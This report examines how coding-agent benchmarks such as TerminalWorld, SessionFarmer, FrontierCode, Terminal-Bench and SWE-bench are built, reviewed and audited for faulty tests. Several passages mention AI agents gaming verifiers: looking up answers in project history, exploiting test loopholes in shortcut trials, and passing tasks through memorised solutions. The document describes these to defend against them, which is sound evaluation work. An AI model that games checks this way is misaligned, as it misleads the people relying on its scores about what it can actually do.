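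Money played a larger part in the losses at the next two stages. More than 90% of the agent's failures to rebuild an environment came from a spending limit, a turn limit or a software error, and less than 2% came from vanished downloads or network errors. At the testing stage, Chu and colleagues judged 61% of the dropped tasks unsolvable or impossible to check, but another 37% hit a cost limit. Together, limits and software errors removed about 5,300 candidates, more than three times as many as survived. A bigger budget would probably have saved some of them. The limits may also have tilted the collection toward simpler environments, since an agent is more likely to run out of money on one with several connected services.

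The surviving tests had to get through three kinds of trial.

- With the full reference solution, every test must pass.
- When nobody does anything, every test must fail.
- With an incomplete version of the reference solution, at least one test must fail.

The last row of the table is different because Chu and colleagues chose the 200 tasks for variety and difficulty, so the other 1,330 did not necessarily fail a check. Four of the researchers ran each reference solution step by step, repaired the environment where necessary, and checked that the instruction stated everything the tests required. The reference solutions for the 200 tasks average about 23% more commands than those in the full set. Models' scores on these tasks correlate only weakly with their Terminal-Bench scores.

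### Reconstructing what the record leaves out

The people who made these records usually wrote for someone who could ask questions. A maintainer can ask for details when a bug report is unclear, and a user can correct a coding agent as it works. A model taking a benchmark gets one instruction and has to work from that alone.

| Record | What it usually contains | What the maker has to reconstruct |
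|---|---|---|
| Merged code change | Bug report, old code, fix and tests | The environment, and details missing from the report |
| Coding session | Requests, corrections, commands and code changes | The limits of the task, a complete instruction, the environment and often the tests |
| Terminal recording | Commands, output, title and description | The goal, the state of the computer and the tests |

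Users rarely explain everything at the start. In 87.6% of SessionFarmer's tasks, at least one requirement came from a message after the first. Lu and colleagues had a model write instructions from different amounts of the record, then checked them against a list of the developer's requirements. For tasks that spanned several sessions, instructions based on the first message fully covered 26% of the requirements, compared with 54% for the whole first session and 75% for the full episode. They attribute the remaining gap to strict grading and to questions in the conversations unrelated to changing code. A GitHub bug report is a bit like a first message, which may help explain why so many SWE-bench instructions turned out to be vague.

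Even when a task is based on a full recording, it can misrepresent what the person was trying to do. Three of TerminalWorld's researchers each audited the same 150 tasks. They read each recording and wrote down what they thought its author wanted before looking at the task. By majority vote, 136 tasks (90.7%) matched the recording's purpose. Some of the other 14 left out the main goal and kept only a minor step. In others, the model had treated a side effect as the goal, or the task used a mock-up of the real workflow. At the same rate, about 140 of the 1,530 tasks would have drifted from the original work. Such a task can still be solvable and fair, but it no longer represents something a person set out to do.

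The auditors were also guessing at the author's intent, though independently of the model. Lu and colleagues ran SessionFarmer on an internal ByteDance project and had four engineers who wrote the original code review 28 of the resulting tasks, with two engineers on each task. Four of the 56 reviews stopped early over which changes or conversations belonged to the task. In the other 52, the engineers always accepted the instruction, and they called it an exact match in 85% of cases. The sample is small and comes from one company, but it is better evidence than an outsider's reading, and few mined benchmarks have anything like it.

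**Environment.** A project's files usually list the software libraries it needs, but not the other tools on the developer's computer. SessionFarmer uses a model to find these tools in the session's commands, then a simple program to check that each tool's name appears in the transcript, in case the model invented one. TerminalWorld's agent builds a container, runs the reference solution, and uses any error message to repair the container before trying again. The agent may not install fake programs just to make the script finish.

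TerminalWorld counts an environment as rebuilt when the reference script finishes without an error, but a script can do that on a computer quite unlike the original. The mock-ups that the auditors found suggest that the rules don't catch every shortcut.

SWE-bench included only code changes that came with tests, so it could use the original programmers' tests. That rule would have excluded most of SessionFarmer's public tasks, because in 57.9% of them the reference solution changes no test files. So a model has to write the tests, and its first drafts tend to be too strict.

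SessionFarmer corrects the tests in two ways. First, one model deliberately breaks the reference solution, violating one requirement at a time, and the tests must catch every broken version. The model that writes the tests isn't shown the broken code, so it can't just test for those particular lines. Then another agent attempts the task without access to the tests or the reference solution. If the tests reject work that looks correct or accept work that looks wrong, the test writer revises them.

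Lu and colleagues measured the effect on 30 tasks where this process had changed the tests, using GPT-6 Astra to judge whether each attempted solution was correct. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the share of correct solutions that the tests wrongly rejected fell from 68% to 34%, but the share of incorrect solutions that they wrongly accepted rose from 8% to 24%. For GPT-5.5, an older model, false rejections fell from 81% to 49% and false acceptances rose from 13% to 30%. The revised tests are better overall but still unreliable on these tasks. Error rates for the whole collection could well be lower, because these 30 tasks were ones whose first tests needed changing.

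TerminalWorld's three trials are weaker in one respect: they use only the reference solution and incomplete versions of it, so they don't check whether the tests would reject a different correct solution. Agents' successful attempts offer some reassurance, because the median overlap between their commands and those in the reference solution was only 21.4%. For example, to extract login details from recorded network traffic, the human had used a program called ettercap, while agents used another program and some Python. The tests therefore accept at least some other solutions. But the comparison covers only attempts that passed, so it doesn't measure how many correct solutions the tests rejected.

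Claude models wrote TerminalWorld's instructions, environments and tests, and Claude Opus 4.7 then came first on the 200 reviewed tasks with 62.5%, ahead of Kimi K2.6 with 57.5%. The way the Claude models phrased each goal and what they checked could make the tasks easier for a related model to understand, though Opus may simply have been the best model. Terminal-Bench's organisers had a similar worry about contributors who relied on coding assistants. Building the same tasks with another company's models and comparing the rankings would test this directly.

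### Permission and private code

Open-source licences generally allow people to reuse code, so a benchmark maker can use a public project's history without asking each programmer. Coding sessions and terminal recordings are more sensitive. They can contain passwords, customer data or the name of an employer's internal system, and their authors may not have expected anyone to turn them into tests.

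Cline's approach gives users the clearest choice, since they have to opt in and only their work on open-source projects is eligible. TerminalWorld relies on people having already published their recordings. Chu and colleagues argue that their software automates what a human viewer would do, which is to watch the recordings and learn from them. They followed the site's rules for automated downloads and screened out recordings with visible credentials or personal information. Still, someone who shared a recording to teach other people did not necessarily agree to help test commercial AI models.

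TerminalWorld links each task to the original recording instead of republishing the transcript. Chu and colleagues say that this respects an author's right to be forgotten, because the link stops working if the author deletes the recording. But the instruction and the reference solution, which consists largely of the author's own commands, stay in the benchmark. An author who wants that material removed would also need a way to have the task withdrawn.

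Companies can also mine their employees' sessions. *RealClawBench* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) used records from an organisation whose staff work with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. The organisation authorised the research in advance under its rules for employee data, and no customers' sessions were included. Such authorisation is weaker than an opt-in if employees had no practical way to refuse. But the privacy checks were more thorough than TerminalWorld's. Lv and colleagues removed or replaced private names, file paths and accounts, and a person reviewed every task. If they could not make a task safe without changing its meaning, they rejected it. A final audit of all 281 released tasks found no remaining personal details or credentials.

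Privacy rules also affect which work enters the benchmark. Lv and colleagues began with 76,155 sessions in which the agent used tools. They acknowledge that tasks involving private services, confidential files or credentials were more likely to be dropped or simplified, though they replaced some private services with stand-ins that behave the same way. Cline-bench excludes private repositories so that outsiders can inspect and rerun every task. These decisions are reasonable, but much professional programming happens in private code.

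Results from an internal ByteDance project suggest that public tasks may miss some weaknesses in AI-written code. GPT-5.6 Terra, running in Codex, solved 26.4% of SessionFarmer's public tasks and 20.8% of the 56 private ones. Lu and colleagues also had an AI judge check whether the code was clear, well designed and consistent with the rest of the project. On the private tasks, the judge rejected 12.6% of the attempts that had passed the tests, compared with 2.1% on the public tasks. This comparison exaggerates the gap because the public figure covers four models and the private figure covers only Terra, whose code also scored worse than the others' on the public tasks. All the private tasks also came from a single project. A higher rejection rate on private tasks is still plausible, because a large company's codebase tends to have local conventions that a model cannot learn from public projects.

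Scale AI gets around the exclusion by using code from startups for part of SWE-bench Pro, but it can't publish those tasks. Outsiders therefore have to choose between public tasks they can inspect and private tasks they must take on trust. A company that only wants to pick an agent for its own programmers can instead mine its own sessions and keep the results in-house. Lu and colleagues designed SessionFarmer mainly for this purpose.

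## Setting the pass criteria and reviewing each submission

Someone has to decide what counts as success before a model can be scored on a task. Makers of coding benchmarks mostly choose between hidden tests, a rubric, and the judgement of the people who own the code. The same work can pass by one standard and fail by another. Reviewers then have to check that the chosen standard works in practice and that the rest of the task is sound.

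### Tests, rubrics and the owners of the code

Hidden tests are the easiest standard to apply, because once someone has written them, a computer can run them the same way on thousands of attempts. But they cover only the behaviour their author thought to check, and they can be too strict. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* acknowledges that some of that benchmark's tests reject correct solutions, even though 93 developers had screened the tasks.

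A rubric can cover qualities that are hard to test, such as whether a report is convincing or a program is easy to read. AcademiClaw, Lu and colleagues' collection of students' problems, has a 100-point rubric for every task and a pass mark of 75. One task is to build a simulation of a black hole that runs in a web browser. The task's rubric allots 10 points for the right files, 15 for the expected graphics components, 25 for plausible physics, 25 for working controls and 25 for resemblance to reference images. Programs check the files, components and controls, and a language model judges the physics and the resemblance. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 71 and failed, mainly because it got only 10 of the 25 points for resemblance.

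The choice of pass mark changes the results. Raising the mark from 75 to 80 would have lowered Opus 4.6's pass rate over the whole collection from 55% to 46.2%. The pass rate of MiniMax M2.7, the weakest model, would have dropped from 37.5% to 23.8%.

Using a language model as the judge adds another source of error. Lu and colleagues compared four candidate judges with human experts on 25 pieces of work. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores correlated with the experts' scores at 0.93, and GPT-5.2's at 0.91. They chose GPT-5.2, which cost less and was not among the models they were testing. A high correlation means the judge and the experts rank the work similarly, but the judge could still score everything a few points higher, which would pass some work that the experts would narrowly fail.

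In practice, the code owners' standard matters most. In an open-source project, a change has no effect until a maintainer merges it. Maintainers can object to duplicated code, unnecessary edits or a design that will cause problems later, none of which a typical test detects. But they have limited time and don't always agree.

### How maintainers judged code that had passed the tests

In March 2026 METR, the nonprofit evaluator, measured how much maintainers' judgments differ from test results. It recruited four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one from Sphinx, which generates documentation, and one from pytest, a testing tool. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes, covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The changes came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Of these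 changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR included the other 31, which had failed, to check whether the tests were rejecting good work.

METR uploaded each change to a private copy of the project on GitHub without telling the maintainers whether a person or a model had written it. The maintainers reviewed it much as they would any pull request, but without the project's usual automatic checks. Two of METR's decisions favoured the models. It asked the maintainers not to object to missing tests, since nobody had told the agents to write any, and it removed leftover debugging files before the review.

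For comparison, the maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human-written changes, all of which the projects had merged at the time, and accepted only 68%. The rejections partly reflect differences of opinion about finishing touches, because on average the maintainers rated the human changes as 90% of the way to being mergeable.

The maintainers accepted roughly a third to a half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests. To allow for the reviewers' strictness, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by the rate for human-written changes, so a rate of 34% would become 50%. The adjusted rates were on average 24 percentage points below the models' scores on the automatic tests, compared with 35 points without the adjustment. METR concludes that, even after the adjustment, maintainers would not merge about half of the changes that pass the tests.

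The human baseline comes from 47 changes, so sampling error alone could put the true human acceptance rate anywhere from about 55% to 80%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. But even at 55%, a rough calculation from METR's averages gives a gap of around 16 points, so the main finding does not depend on the exact baseline.

When the maintainers rejected a change, they gave one of three main reasons:

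- The change did not fix the reported problem, or it had bugs.
- It broke other parts of the project.
- The code was poor, for example because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions.

The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more cases where its code passed without properly solving the problem. They accepted only slightly more submissions from Opus 4 than from 3.7 Sonnet, though more of Opus 4's failures were only about code quality. Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models.

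Some of the changes that passed the tests were wrong, so they were false acceptances and the gap isn't only a matter of taste. METR also tried a lower bar, counting any change that a maintainer rated more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. The models' scores were still about half their test scores, which would be surprising if the maintainers had mainly objected to small details.

The tests rarely rejected correct solutions. The 31 failed changes covered 27 tasks, and the maintainers found a wrongly rejected solution on only one task. This sample is too small to overturn OpenAI's finding that some tests are too strict, but it suggests that leniency was the bigger problem on these three projects.

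METR notes that the agents had a single attempt, while a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again. It does not claim to have found a limit on what the models can do, because better instructions might fix many of the quality problems. The study covers one agent setup and mostly small fixes, with the human versions averaging about 17 changed lines. Reviewers may also have recognised some of the old human changes.

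METR also found that maintainers' acceptance rate was rising 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but it treats this as weak evidence. The difference was not significant at the 5% level, and it shrank to 4.1 points, well within the margin of error, when METR counted only models that were the best available at their release. The newest model in the study, Sonnet 4.5, is now more than a year old, so the acceptance rates are a poor guide to current agents. They are better evidence about the tests, which have not become more thorough since then.

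### FrontierCode's written standards

METR's method requires a maintainer to read every attempt, which is impractical for a benchmark that people want to run on each new model. FrontierCode is an attempt to write down maintainers' standards so that software can apply them. Lu and colleagues at Cognition, a different group from AcademiClaw's, released the first version in June 2026. More than 20 maintainers wrote its 150 tasks, which come from 36 open-source projects.

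Each task's rubric has two kinds of criteria. "Blockers" cover problems that would make the maintainer refuse to merge the change, such as a wrong result, poor performance or edits to unrelated files. The rest cover lesser problems, such as poor readability. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets, including the blockers.

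Cognition checks the criteria in several ways:

- Ordinary tests check what the code does, and the project's own build and style checks have to succeed.
- The tests that the agent wrote must fail on the original code. If they pass there, they do not detect the problem that the agent was supposed to fix.
- Limits on the size and location of the change catch unnecessary edits.
- A language model can adapt the hidden tests to a solution that uses different names or error messages from the reference solution. This reduces false rejections.
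- A language model judges matters such as whether the code follows the project's conventions.

One task, from a C++ project called jsonschema, shows how strict this can be. The agent has to create a function, LOG_WARNING, and use it for every warning the program prints. When a warning was several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line and sent the rest straight to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, but the solution fails because one of the blockers requires the whole message to go through the function.

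Lu and colleagues defend this blocker on the grounds that if someone later changes LOG_WARNING to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line of each message will go there. The objection is reasonable, and a test of the program's output would miss the problem. But in a real project the maintainer would probably leave a comment, and the contributor would fix the code in a few minutes. FrontierCode allows no second round, so a score of zero can mean either a broken change or one that needed only a small correction to be accepted.

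Cognition checks its rubrics extensively. Each task's author first tries to get a passing score with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution, and Cognition's agent, Devin, looks for further loopholes. The author then writes a correct solution that differs from the reference, to see whether the rubric wrongly rejects it. Finally, the author writes four solutions of different quality, which should get scores spread between 0 and 100%. An experienced contributor and a Cognition researcher review the result, and researchers solve a random selection of the tasks themselves.

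Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement in accuracy over SWE-bench Pro, but they describe it in one place as a reduction in false acceptances and in another as a reduction in all wrong verdicts, which would include false rejections. The difference matters because a rubric with many blockers is more likely to be too strict than too lenient, and a lower rate of false acceptances would not rule out excessive strictness. Cognition also made the comparison itself, on tasks that outsiders cannot inspect. The checks on the rubrics make some improvement likely, but its size is uncertain.

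The latest version came out in October. According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), it draws on 55% more repositories than version 1.1 and has 43% more blockers, and its average reference solution changes 89% more lines. The table shows five of the eight models that Cognition compared on both versions.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
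| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

These are rubric scores, not the share of changes that could be merged, because a solution that clears every blocker can still lose points on minor criteria. The scores also depend on the agent software. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that Cognition runs models in different agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Devin, and that Cognition gives zero to any run in which the agent unfairly consulted a source containing the solution.

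The new version separates the models much more clearly. The gap between Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3 grew from about 10 points to 28. *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) had advertised a score of 50% on version 1.1 for SWE-2, Cognition's own model. On version 2.0, SWE-2 fell from third of the eight models to sixth, so Cognition's changes to the benchmark did not favour its own model.

In 80% of the new tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, up from 60% in the first version. Reviewers often found subtle errors in the merged code, and in one case an AI agent found a security vulnerability, which Cognition reported to the project. When a benchmark takes its tasks from merged changes, a maintainer's approval at the time is good evidence that a change was acceptable, but it doesn't guarantee that the change is correct.

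### Whose taste the rubric reflects

The Context's *FrontierCode* (2026), a commentary on the first version of the FrontierCode benchmark, argues that its scores reflect what these particular maintainers would merge into their own projects, rather than code quality in general. Other maintainers would have chosen different blockers and given them different weights. Cognition's review can make the judgements more consistent, but Lu and colleagues themselves call rubric design inherently subjective. Because the tasks are private, outsiders can't examine the criteria, which is a bigger drawback for a subjective benchmark than for one based on tests.

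METR's human baseline gives some idea of how serious this is. Maintainers in that study rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had merged. If opinions within a single project differ that much, a rubric written by one maintainer probably contains some blockers that a colleague would not enforce. This affects comparisons between models less than absolute scores, because every model is judged by the same preferences, though a model that happens to write code the way the maintainer likes it will still have an advantage. Cognition could measure the problem by asking a second maintainer of each project which blockers they would enforce. If the two mostly agreed, the objection would be much weaker.

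FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench also differ in how much an instruction should tell the agent. FrontierCode 2.0 puts more weight on what Cognition calls thoroughness, meaning requirements that a good programmer would infer without being told. For example, the instruction may mention a bug in one part of the code when a similar part has the same bug, and the agent is expected to fix both. Terminal-Bench's reviewers instead want the instruction alone to be enough for someone to work out what the tests will check.

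A failure is easier to interpret when the instruction states every requirement, because the agent was told what it had to do. Users rarely write such complete instructions, so Cognition's approach is closer to everyday work. But it's often hard to tell whether a missing requirement is one a competent programmer would infer or one the author forgot, so FrontierCode depends more on its reviewers' judgement.

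### One task's path through Terminal-Bench 3.0

Cognition's example of a fully specified task is vf2-speedup-networkx, from Terminal-Bench 4.0. NetworkX is a Python library for analysing networks. The agent has to write a faster replacement for the part that determines whether two networks have the same structure. The verifier first checks that the answers match NetworkX's, then that the new code is at least 5,000 times faster on average, and the instruction states both conditions.

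It can be hard to tell whether a task that every agent fails is very difficult or unfair, and whether an agent that passes has done the work or found a way around it. Justin Bauer, a researcher at Snorkel AI who writes and reviews tasks for Terminal-Bench, explains that each stage of review exists because of a particular fault. The following sequence comes from Bauer's account and Terminal-Bench's announcement of version 3.0.

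1. A language model and a human reviewer assess the contributor's proposal and turn away unsuitable ideas. A reviewer of the network task might ask whether anyone would pay for such a speed-up.

2. Simple programs check the submitted files. They look for formatting mistakes, problems with file paths, and a missing "canary", a distinctive piece of text that helps AI developers keep the benchmark out of their training data. They also confirm that the verifier does not download anything while it runs, since a download could fail or change and alter the result.

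3. An automated reviewer applies a rubric with 35 criteria. One is whether the instruction contains enough information to derive the tests, which catches hidden requirements. If the network task's instruction had asked only for "faster" code, it should have failed here, because nobody could have guessed the figure of 5,000. Another criterion is whether the task is hard for a good reason or merely tedious.

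4. The reference solution must score 1, and an attempt that does nothing must score 0. The first condition catches broken environments and tests that even the author's answer can't pass. The second catches a verifier that gives credit for no work. Both checks run again whenever someone edits the task.

5. Strong agents attempt the task, and reviewers read the records of what they did. The aim is to confirm that the agents fail because the work is beyond them, and not because of a vague instruction or a faulty environment.

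6. Other agents receive instructions to look for a way to pass without doing the work. If one succeeds, the verifier has a loophole. As a further safeguard, Terminal-Bench runs the verifier in a separate container from the agent and passes only the agent's finished files across.

7. A reviewer and then a senior reviewer decide whether to accept the task. Specialists in the field consider whether it is realistic and whether the instruction says too little or too much. This catches problems that take knowledge of the subject to recognise. Version 3.0 had eight senior reviewers for the 74 tasks that it released and for the submissions that it turned down.

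Most tasks go through several rounds of these checks, which often lead to repairs instead of rejection. When an agent finds a shortcut, the task's author often rewrites the verifier to examine the final result instead of the method. When no agent can solve a task, the usual fix is to make the instruction and the tests match, which doesn't necessarily make the work easier.

The fourth step takes little effort and its result is indisputable, but like TerminalWorld's trials, it can't expose a verifier that rejects every correct answer except the reference solution. Terminal-Bench relies mainly on agents' attempts and human reviewers to expose that fault, while FrontierCode requires its authors to write a different correct solution. Agents' attempts can reveal a false rejection only if one of the agents produces a correct solution. That may never happen on the hardest tasks, which are Terminal-Bench's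 priority, so the check is weakest there. Bauer later found a small number of tasks that had passed every step and were still unsolvable as written.

### What AcademiClaw's reviewers rejected

Few projects publish their reasons for rejecting tasks, but AcademiClaw does. Two experts independently reviewed each of the 230 candidate tasks and discussed any disagreements, removing 150 over two rounds. The table lists Lu and colleagues' counts next to the Terminal-Bench steps that address the same problem.

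| Reason for rejection | Tasks | Nearest step in Terminal-Bench's review |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty scoring: inconsistent, open to shortcuts or too coarse | 57 | Reference and empty attempts, shortcut trials, human review |
| Ambiguous instruction, or no clear statement of what to produce | 34 | The 35-criterion rubric, human review |
| Too easy, or badly posed | 28 | Proposal, agent trials |
| Too many tasks from the same field | 18 | Proposal |
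| Environment that others could not reproduce | 13 | Reference attempt |

Scoring faults were the largest group, at 38% of the rejections. The true share of submissions with such faults was probably higher, because students could revise and resubmit a task when an expert found that its scoring was not reproducible. Scoring faults account for 43% of the rejections if we exclude the 18 tasks from crowded fields, which weren't necessarily faulty.

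This fits what the contributors had to do. They were unpaid undergraduate volunteers from a course on language models. They already had a problem from their own work, which gave them a topic and a rough idea of its difficulty. But they also had to write a program to score open-ended work, which most people have never done. A student can recognise a good simulation of a black hole without being able to write code that does so. Professional contributors might make fewer of these mistakes, though Bauer also mentions mismatches between instructions and tests in Terminal-Bench, many of whose contributors are experienced developers.

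Coarse scoring can be hard to spot even after review. All six models scored exactly 25 out of 100 on one accepted task, debugging a web application. Lu and colleagues interpret this as a shared weakness in the models, but a scoring program that gives different partial solutions the same score would produce the same result.

Organisers can reduce scoring faults before the experts begin. They can run the scoring program several times on the same answer to see whether the result changes, and test it on a few deliberately poor answers and one correct answer that takes an unusual approach. They can also leave most of the programming to engineers, as Agents' Last Exam does, so that contributors only have to explain how to recognise good work.

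## Finding faulty tasks after release

Some faulty tasks get through even a careful review, and people often find them only when studying why models fail. Since 2025, AI companies, data vendors, research groups and individual programmers have rechecked several well-known benchmarks and found faults in anywhere from a few percent to about a third of the tasks, though the figures depend heavily on which tasks they examined.

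### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was itself the result of an audit. In 2024 OpenAI had three developers rate each of 1,699 tasks drawn at random from the 2,294 in SWE-bench. They scored, from 0 to 3, how vague the bug report was and how likely the tests were to reject a correct solution. A single score of 2 or 3 removed a task. The developers flagged the tests in 61.1% of the sample and the bug report in 38.3%, and the full screening removed 68.3%. In one case, a user had reported that scikit-learn ignored a setting named "copy". To pass the tests, a solution had to issue a warning with the exact wording that the maintainers had settled on in a later discussion that the model never saw.

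OpenAI admitted that this rule would throw out some sound tasks, but it should have left few faulty ones. An early check supported this. In June 2025, Brand and Denain found 85 tasks that none of the five best submissions on the leaderboard had solved (*What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*). They checked 40 of these by hand, judged 14 invalid, and estimated that 5–10% of the whole benchmark was faulty.

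In February 2026 OpenAI published a much higher figure, from an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they raised. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 tasks. OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks, so at least 16% of the 500 are faulty.

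The gap between the two estimates is more likely to come from OpenAI's larger team than from different standards, because Brand and Denain deliberately judged harshly to get an upper bound. Each extra reviewer is another chance to notice a fault, and OpenAI examined more than three times as many tasks.

About 49 of the 82 faulty tasks had **overly strict tests**, which require details of the original fix that don't matter. One comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. A user wanted its companion program, pyreverse, to read the data types that programmers note in their code and show them in its diagrams. The programmer who made the change created a function named get_annotation, and the tests load it by name, but the bug report never mentions that name. If a model solves the problem without a function of that name, the test file crashes before checking anything.

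Another 26 tasks had **overly wide tests**, which check for things the instruction didn't specify. One involves SymPy's function nthroot_mod, which solves equations of the form xⁿ = a (mod p), where the two sides only have to leave the same remainder when divided by p. If p divides a, then x = 0 is a solution, and a user reported that the function left it out. The merged pull request fixed this and two other issues. The tests cover all three, but the model receives only the report about the missing zero. OpenAI found that models often fixed exactly what the report described and then failed the tests for the other two issues. The remaining seven or so tasks had assorted problems.

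A maker could repair the SymPy task by deleting the extra tests or by adding the other two issues to the instruction. OpenAI now calls this category "underspecified prompts", which implies that the fault is in the instruction rather than the tests.

These faults matter most near the top of the leaderboard. When OpenAI published its audit, the best score was 80.9%, or roughly 405 tasks solved, and only 418 tasks were free of known faults. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which OpenAI took as a sign that the model had seen the answers in training. At this level, a lead of one or two points may only mean that a model passed a few more faulty tasks.

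OpenAI's choice of tasks also made it more likely to find tests that reject correct work. Such tests make models fail, and OpenAI checked tasks that o3 could not reliably solve. Most tests that accept wrong work would be among the 362 tasks that nobody checked, because they let models pass. METR's maintainers read code that had passed and found many tests that had accepted wrong work.

### SWE-bench Pro

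In its July 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI first used an automatic filter to examine the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks. The filter flagged 286 tasks, which OpenAI then had reviewed in two separate ways.

In the first review, agents built on Codex investigated each task several times. They could run the tests and read the surrounding code, which helps in judging whether a programmer could infer a missing detail from the project's conventions. A researcher read the agents' summaries and made the final decision. Together they found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second review, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken tasks (34.1%).

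The reviewers again found overly strict tests and underspecified instructions, and also found misleading instructions and tests that check too little. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from the OpenLibrary project in which the description specified one space but the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instruction would fail. Scale AI's staff had rewritten the problem statements and added lists of requirements to prevent such mismatches, but evidently missed some.

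The true share of broken tasks could be higher than OpenAI's estimate of about 30%, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged. It could also be lower, because the engineers were reviewing flagged tasks, which may have made them more inclined to find fault even though they formed their own view before seeing the filter's analysis. Including some unflagged tasks in the review would have tested both possibilities.

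OpenAI also stood to gain from the result. The Decoder reports that in a coding index by the analytics firm Artificial Analysis, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 had scored 31 points on SWE-bench Pro and between 64 and 84 on other tests. But the retraction was also embarrassing, because OpenAI had recommended the benchmark only five months earlier.

Models' scores seem inconsistent with the audit. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the highest possible pass rate should be about 70%, yet the best pass rate on the 731 tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Even if the model that passed 80.3%, or 587 tasks, solved all 531 in which the agents found no fault, it must also have passed 56 of the 200 broken ones. By the engineers' count, it must have passed at least 105 of 249 broken tasks.

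Some broken tasks can still be passed. Some have weak tests, which make the task easier by giving credit for incomplete work. This was the label the engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks, and the agents chose it for 4.1%. A model can also pass an overly strict test by guessing the name that the original programmer used, or by having memorized it in training. So a score of 80.3% is possible on this benchmark, but it includes passes that a sound verifier would have rejected.

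### How grading errors change a score

If p is the share of a model's attempts that are really correct, then

observed pass rate = p × (1 − false rejection rate) + (1 − p) × false acceptance rate

Suppose a model gets 60% of its attempts right, and the verifier rejects 20% of correct solutions and accepts 5% of wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, the results would be:

| | Verifier passes | Verifier fails | Total |
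|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Wrong | 2 | 38 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Suppose faulty tasks cause a model that gets 60% right to score only 50%. With the same faults, a model that gets 80% right would score 65%, so the gap between the two shrinks from 20 points to 15. A perfect model would score only 80%, and people might mistake the missing 20 points for work that models can't yet do.

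The same 12 wrong rejections are 12% of all attempts, 20% of the correct solutions and 24% of the failures, so anyone who quotes an error rate has to say what it is a share of. The best-known audit of SWE-bench Pro before OpenAI's shows how much confusion this can cause.

Datacurve, a company that sells coding data to AI developers, published that audit in May 2026 to launch its own benchmark, DeepSWE. Epoch AI describes DeepSWE as 113 tasks written from scratch for 91 open-source projects, with hand-written verifiers that check what the code does. Datacurve picked 30 tasks at random from each of SWE-bench Pro and DeepSWE and ran ten model setups three times on each task. A language model judged whether each solution worked. According to VentureBeat, SWE-bench Pro's verifiers accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. The figures for DeepSWE were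 0.3% and 1.1%.

That wording suggests that the percentages are shares of the wrong and the correct solutions, respectively. Noqta's *AI Coding Benchmarks Are Broken. Here's What to Measure* (2026) describes the 24% in the same way, but also claims that about a third of the trials were graded incorrectly. These claims conflict, because verifiers that misjudge 24% of the correct solutions and 8.5% of the wrong ones can't misjudge more than 24% overall. Adding 8.5% and 24% gives roughly a third, but that makes sense only if both are shares of all 789 trials. That would mean the verifiers accepted about 67 wrong solutions and rejected about 189 correct ones.

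Another figure supports a different reading. Noqta counts 38 improper passes, in most of which the agent had looked up the answer in the project's history. If these were all the wrong acceptances, 8.5% would be a share of about 447 trials, not 789. Applying the 24% to the remaining 342 trials gives 82 wrong rejections, and the verifiers would have misjudged about 15% of all trials. The published accounts don't show which reading is correct. SWE-bench Pro's average score in this sample was about 16 points too low under the first reading and about 6 points too low under the second.

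Datacurve's audit also warrants caution because the company was promoting a rival benchmark and examined only 30 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks. A full set of runs would have produced 900 trials per benchmark, but the audit includes 789 for SWE-bench Pro and 735 for DeepSWE. The language model used as a judge can also make mistakes, though it was probably not judging at random, since it nearly always agreed with DeepSWE's verifiers. OpenAI's later audit supports the general finding, since it also found many faulty tasks in SWE-bench Pro and more faults that reject correct solutions than faults that accept wrong ones.

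DeepSWE also had problems. Within days of its release, Kim ran all 113 reference solutions through their verifiers (*Auditing DeepSWE*, 2026). At first, every one failed. Kim reasoned that 113 identical failures must have a single cause, and found that the audit's setup lacked a piece of Docker software. After the fix, four solutions still failed, and they failed again when Kim ran each one alone.

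Those four tasks are 3.5% of the benchmark. Kim did not determine whether the tasks were broken, the tests were unreliable or the software environment had changed since release. Datacurve could have missed them by chance, because a random sample of 30 tasks would leave out all four about 29% of the time. The whole check took less than an hour and cost less than a dollar.

### Why hard tasks are more often faulty

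Many benchmark makers keep only the tasks that current models fail. This removes easy tasks, but it also raises the share of faulty ones. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 tasks and 3% of them have faults that make them impossible to pass. Models solve 80% of the 970 sound tasks, or 776, and none of the 30 faulty ones. After the maker drops the solved tasks, 194 sound tasks and 30 faulty ones remain. Filtering alone has raised the share of faulty tasks from 3% to 13%.

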